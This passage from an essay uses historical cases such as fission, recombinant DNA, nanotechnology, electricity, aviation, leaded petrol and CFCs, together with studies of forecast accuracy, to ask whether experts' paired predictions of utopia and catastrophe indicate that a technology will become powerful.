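The original fear was probably excessive for most experiments, and the precautions let scientists find that out with little disruption. The pause lasted less than a year but gave scientists time to test the bacteria and build weaker strains, and insulin still reached patients eight years after the letter. Scientists had good reason to worry about the experiments in 1974 and to stop worrying about most of them a few years later.

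### Fifty years on, and a new warning

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Some admired the original meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Others complained that a small group of experts had decided for everyone, and had set aside ethics and weapons to agree on laboratory safety.

Two months earlier, 38 scientists had warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread unchecked through people,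 animals and plants.

Nobody can make such a bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards making one before they changed their minds. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence shows it would be safe.

The scientists who warned that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe expected only modest benefits from creating them. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Biologists evidently don't predict a utopia alongside every danger they describe, so it is a little more informative when experts do predict both. The warning was also easier to follow because researchers would lose little from a ban on mirror bacteria, whereas a permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have deprived patients of insulin, growth hormone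 and much else.

### What the two records have in common

In both cases, leading scientists recognised early that the technology was powerful, but they were much worse at predicting which effects it would have, and when. Fission killed a great many people 11 years before Calder Hall opened. Recombinant DNA produced medicines within a decade, and the feared epidemics never happened. Someone who knew only that experts saw great promise and great danger in both could not have predicted this difference.

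New evidence also increased fears about fission and reduced fears about recombinant DNA. Once physicists learned how fission worked, a bomb became an engineering problem rather than a fantasy, while biologists lost most of their worries as they learned how engineered bacteria behaved. Asilomar is therefore not a general reason to expect fears to shrink with study, nor is Hiroshima a reason to expect them to grow.

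Neither case fits the idea that warnings are a form of advertising. The signers of the 1974 letter called for a halt to their own experiments, and they brought years of regulation on their field. One of them, Herbert Boyer, later made a fortune from Genentech, but he didn't co-found it until 1976. Strauss had the clearest interest in promoting his technology, because he ran the agency in charge of it. His famous forecast was purely utopian and one of the least accurate.

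Today's AI resembles recombinant DNA in 1974 because the technology already works and people can test it for particular dangers. AI that improves itself far beyond human ability is more like atomic energy before 1938. Forecasters can give reasons to think it is possible, but nobody has shown how to build it. Forecasters' dates for it deserve about as much trust as the dates Wells gave for his atomic war.

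## Technologies that break the pattern

Few people write histories of the warnings about inventions that came to nothing, so famous cases such as fission and recombinant DNA make paired claims of utopia and catastrophe look more reliable than they are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in most arguments about whether long-range forecasts can work, where supporters cite a few that look prescient and skeptics cite a few that failed badly. Examples of both kinds are easy to find. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that some experts confidently called flight and spaceflight impossible, while others announced that flying cars, moon bases and cures for cancer were about to arrive.

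A fair test needs both powerful and weak technologies, including some of each that drew paired claims and some that didn't. Inventions that inspired little hope or fear are as necessary as the famous ones, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often people make paired claims about weak technologies.

A workable rule for sorting real cases is that a technology drew paired claims if, before it came into wide use, scientists, engineers or serious writers said both that it could end some great evil, such as war, poverty or most disease, and that it could kill at least a million people or ruin whole countries. The hope and the fear may come from different people, since old records seldom give one person's whole view. A technology counts as powerful if it has so far killed or saved at least a million people, or changed how most people in rich countries live or work, and as weak if it hasn't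 yet done any of these.

Any such rule is partly arbitrary. The two atomic bombs killed far fewer than a million people, but fission passes this one because of nuclear power, which the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

### Nanotechnology: both extremes promised, neither delivered

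In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything by placing atoms precisely. They could make goods cheap and plentiful, repair damaged cells and reverse ageing. They could also copy themselves, and if each took 1,000 seconds to build another, one would become 68 billion in ten hours, as long as the raw materials lasted. Drexler warned that tough, fast-multiplying replicators might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

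Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need many tiny arms to control a chemical reaction, that there was no room for them all, and that atoms would stick to the arms. He and Drexler debated the question in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a contest between two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates.

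Drexler answered that assemblers wouldn't need arms of that kind. He argued that molecular machinery must be possible because living cells already build proteins by bringing the right molecules together. Smalley replied that the cell's machinery works in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. They disagreed mainly about how much biology proves. Cells show that some molecular machines can build things, including copies of themselves, but not that engineers could design one that builds almost anything.

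Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, complained that Smalley was denying "both the promise and the peril". Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold forecasts, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment, overcome disease and lengthen life. With three years of the decade left, nobody has built an assembler. (The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the records of several well-known futurists, scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7% accuracy.)

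The promise of molecular manufacturing helped attract money to nanotechnology, even though much of the field disowned it. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, reported in 2004 that when politicians in Washington discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing. The industry's spokesmen were offering much more modest products, such as stain-resistant trousers.

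In June 2004 the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix on safe molecular-scale manufacturing. The paper argued that machines that can't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a good reason to build the dangerous kind. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that the scare had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries. He had dropped runaway replicators as a route to catastrophe, but he still thought the technology would be enormously powerful.

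Chemists have since made molecular motors, and three of the field's pioneers won a Nobel Prize in 2016. But in forty years, Drexler's assemblers have brought neither the abundance nor the ruin predicted for them. They are the clearest case of a technology that attracted both predictions and has so far been weak.

### Electricity: utopia without the catastrophe

Both sides of the AI debate like to compare AI to electricity. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) describes many hopeful forecasts made when electricity was new. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man wakes in the year 2000 to find electric homes and no poverty or war. The novel sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and engineers began to make similarly hopeful predictions. James Gordon, who was seeking customers for his electrical projects, predicted in 1892 that most manual labour would become unnecessary.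 The physicist William Crookes hoped that electricity might control the weather, so that it rained only at night.

American Heritage's *Predicting the Present* describes a survey in which a press agency asked 74 prominent Americans, before the Chicago world's fair of 1893, what life would be like in the 1990s. The secretary of the Treasury expected cheap electricity to run lifts, household gadgets and carriages. Hardly anyone foresaw air travel, and nobody mentioned the petrol car. The reviewer was struck most by how little the respondents suspected of the disasters to come, though the First World War was only 21 years away. Even the gloomiest respondent, a former senator, expected cheap power and worried mainly about a wider gap between rich and poor.

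People did fear electricity, but mostly because it might kill them in the street. Thomas Edison (1889), in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, cited a record of nearly 100 deaths and said he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because his company sold direct current and its rivals sold alternating current. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, Harold Brown, an engineer campaigning against alternating current, reported 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. The deaths were real, but alternating current still became the standard for power grids around the world. A businessman like Edison can profit from calling a competitor's product dangerous, which is quite different from calling his own product dangerous.

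Larger fears existed but were marginal. In 1896 the Otago Witness, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a comic sketch in which an inventor destroys England by pressing an electric button. *Tesla Declares He Will Abolish War*, a newspaper report from November 1898, reported that the inventor Nikola Tesla had demonstrated a working model of a remote-controlled boat and said it would make the world's navies useless. *Nikola Tesla's Latest*, printed the same day, said his invention would make war too terrible and expensive to fight.

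Tesla's prediction is hard to classify because he described terrible destruction but expected the threat of it to bring peace. Electricity drew no paired claims under the rule above, because serious forecasters didn't expect it to kill millions or ruin countries, though counting Tesla's weapon would change that result.

### Aviation: an end to war, or to cities

Hopes that flight would end war began before anyone had flown an aeroplane. In *To Make War Unthinkable*, a newspaper interview from 1899, the Polish inventor Jan Szczepanik proposed an airship with an electric motor powered from the ground. Orville Wright recalled in 1917 that he and his brother had expected their aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. He thought scouts in the air would see every army coming, so neither side could surprise the other.

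In H. G. Wells's *The War in the Air*, published in 1908 after the Wrights had flown, fleets of airships and flying machines wreck the world's great cities and civilisation collapses. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, his 1901 book *Anticipations* gave the aeroplane only a footnote, although about 80% of its dozens of predictions were at least partly right.

Between the world wars, governments took that fear seriously but overestimated the danger. In 1937 British planners expected a German air attack to kill 600,000 people in 60 days. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War. But it killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and probably more than a million worldwide during the war. Wells was right that bombing would devastate cities, but wrong that it would bring down civilisation. The Wrights' hope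 failed completely. Aviation's great benefit turned out to be cheap travel, with about five billion passenger journeys a year.

The sociologist William Ogburn made a strange prediction about family aircraft in 1946. He reasoned that some families would have fewer children because they would be paying for an aircraft, according to Caslon Analytics' guide to old forecasts.

### Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons: harm without the warning

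Paired predictions of utopia and catastrophe can't help anyone notice a danger that nobody mentions. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from "knocking". The companies that sold it promised smoother, more efficient cars, not utopia. They dismissed the danger even after workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the next year an oil executive called the additive an apparent gift of God.

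Some outsiders foresaw the harm. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He was right, and leaded petrol for cars remained on sale until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

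Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 he showed that the new gas had neither of these known dangers by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. NASA scientists later estimated that without limits, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

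Nobody could have learned from early forecasts about refrigerators that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. CFCs and leaded petrol were both powerful technologies, but experts didn't predict both utopia and catastrophe for either. They are good evidence that a lack of warnings doesn't make a technology safe.

### What happens when one case moves

The table sorts ten technologies by the rule. The weak ones without paired claims are flying cars, the paperless office and mass supersonic flight. Gooday lists the last two among the futures that never arrived. Supersonic flight did attract one extreme warning. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from a large fleet could destroy about half of the ozone layer. But its promoters promised only faster travel, so the claims were not paired.

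| | Powerful | Weak so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired claims** | Fission, recombinant DNA, aviation | Molecular assemblers |
| **No paired claims** | Electricity, leaded petrol, CFCs | Mass supersonic flight, flying cars, the paperless office |

Three of the six powerful technologies (50%) and one of the four weak ones (25%) drew paired claims. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a listener's estimate of the probability that a technology is powerful from 10% to 18%. But a different, defensible choice would change the ratio a great deal.

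| Choice | Paired, among powerful | Paired, among weak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA doesn't count, because biologists' hopes were mild | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Electricity counts as paired, because of Tesla | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2.7 |
| "Nanotechnology" includes computer chips, so it is powerful | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Infinite |
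| The list has 30 forgotten failures instead of three | 3 of 6 | 1 of 31 | 15.5 |

The infinite ratio would mean that paired claims prove a technology is powerful, which is absurd. It arises because the paired, weak group had only one case and is empty without it. It is also debatable whether chips count as nanotechnology, since their smallest parts are a few billionths of a metre across and many official definitions include anything that small.

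The last row is more troubling because people can change the ratio without reclassifying any technology. They can raise it by listing more failed inventions that inspired little hope or fear, of which there is an almost unlimited supply, or lower it just as easily by searching old newspapers for forgotten inventors who promised both peace and annihilation. Even if someone had drawn the ten technologies at random, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.3 to 13. These cases can refute the idea that paired claims are always a sign of a powerful technology, or that every powerful technology attracts them, but they can't provide a usable estimate of the ratio.

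### Studies that counted the failures too

Several researchers have avoided hand-picked examples by checking large sets of old forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were no better than other people at predicting their own technology. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than the technology itself, which fits the records of fission and recombinant DNA.

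In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considered this method reasonable enough not to need repeating. The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct.

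*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300 forecasts. Forecasts that relied on experts best predicted whether something would happen, while those based on numerical data best predicted when. Forecasters were as likely to predict that a technology would arrive later than it did as earlier, so the study doesn't support the idea that they habitually expect technologies too soon.

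Mullins, a member of that team, then did a larger study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Hesampled 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Of the 128 about technology, 47 (37%) succeeded. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 of 91 succeeding. In a well-known 1964 RAND Corporation report, which mostly collected expert opinion, only 11 of 61 checked forecasts succeeded.

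Military forecasts seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

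Much of the gap between 37% and 76% comes from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain robot by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because a working system existed by the deadline. Mullins would count it as a failure because the robot came 15 years early, and she allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, here seven and a half years either way.

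None of these studies reports separate results for forecasters who expected both great good and great harm. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its subject, method and time frame, but not whether the forecaster expected both. Kott and Perconti removed some of the evidence by turning statements that a technology was possible if research went well into statements that it would exist, and by leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where forecasters would have had most reason to fear catastrophe. They also acknowledge that they didn't look for important technologies that nobody had predicted, so their method would miss a surprise like the ozone hole.

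*Mapping Technological Futures* (2025) used software to give each text in a large collection about technology separate scores for optimism and pessimism. The median optimism score was about 71% higher than the median pessimism score, and artificial intelligence and the metaverse were among the topics discussed most pessimistically. But a text can be gloomy without predicting catastrophe, and a topic can score high on both measures because some people write about it optimistically and others pessimistically.

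### The dataset that would settle it

A proper test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every invention in a set of old encyclopaedia yearbooks or government research plans. One team would record the hopes and fears people expressed about each technology in its first ten years, along with who expressed them, whether the same person expressed both, what probabilities they gave and what they stood to gain. A second team, which hadn't seen those records, would judge how powerful each technology became. Both teams would have to fix their definitions in advance, so that nobody could reclassify nanotechnology or Tesla afterwards to get a better result.

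Such a list would need to be long. If the true likelihood ratio were 4, as in the earlier invented example, researchers with 300 technologies could expect to narrow it to a range of about 2.7 to 6. Compiling the list would take a lot of archival reading, but Mullins has already gathered hundreds of old forecasts, and her source documents would be a reasonable place to start.

Some of the record would still be hard to use. Muehlhauser found that old forecasters seldom gave probabilities and often wrote too vaguely to be judged right or wrong. One 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might mean a chess computer or something nobody had built by then. People also make claims about a technology because it already looks promising, so the teams would need to record how advanced it was when each person spoke.

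### What the stronger cases had

How far a technology had advanced when people made predictions about it is probably a better guide to its power than whether they predicted both utopia and catastrophe. By 1974, biologists could move genes between species. Edison had lit lamps before engineers promised electric cities, although he was two years late and investors in gas companies had panicked unnecessarily. Wells mentioned the aeroplane in a footnote before the Wrights flew and wrote a whole novel about it afterwards. Drexler had calculations and an analogy with living cells, but no machine that could build even a simple part of itself.

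Early fission is the exception, since Soddy made his forecast long before anyone knew a mechanism. So the lack of a known mechanism doesn't show that a technology will fail. But people who have only the forecast can't tell whether the technology will turn out like the atomic bomb or like the molecular assembler.

A working prototype isn't enough to make a technology powerful, either. A flying car flew in 1949, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but neither became cheap or convenient enough to change how most people travel. Albright suggested that the 1967 forecasts about computing did so well because computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper for years and continued to do so. Supersonic airliners had no such trend. Concorde's fuel bills and sonic booms were about as bad when it retired in 2003 as when it entered service.

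A known mechanism, a working prototype and years of measured improvement therefore seem to be better signs that a technology is powerful than predictions of utopia or catastrophe. But these signs come from a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so they need the same blind test as paired claims.
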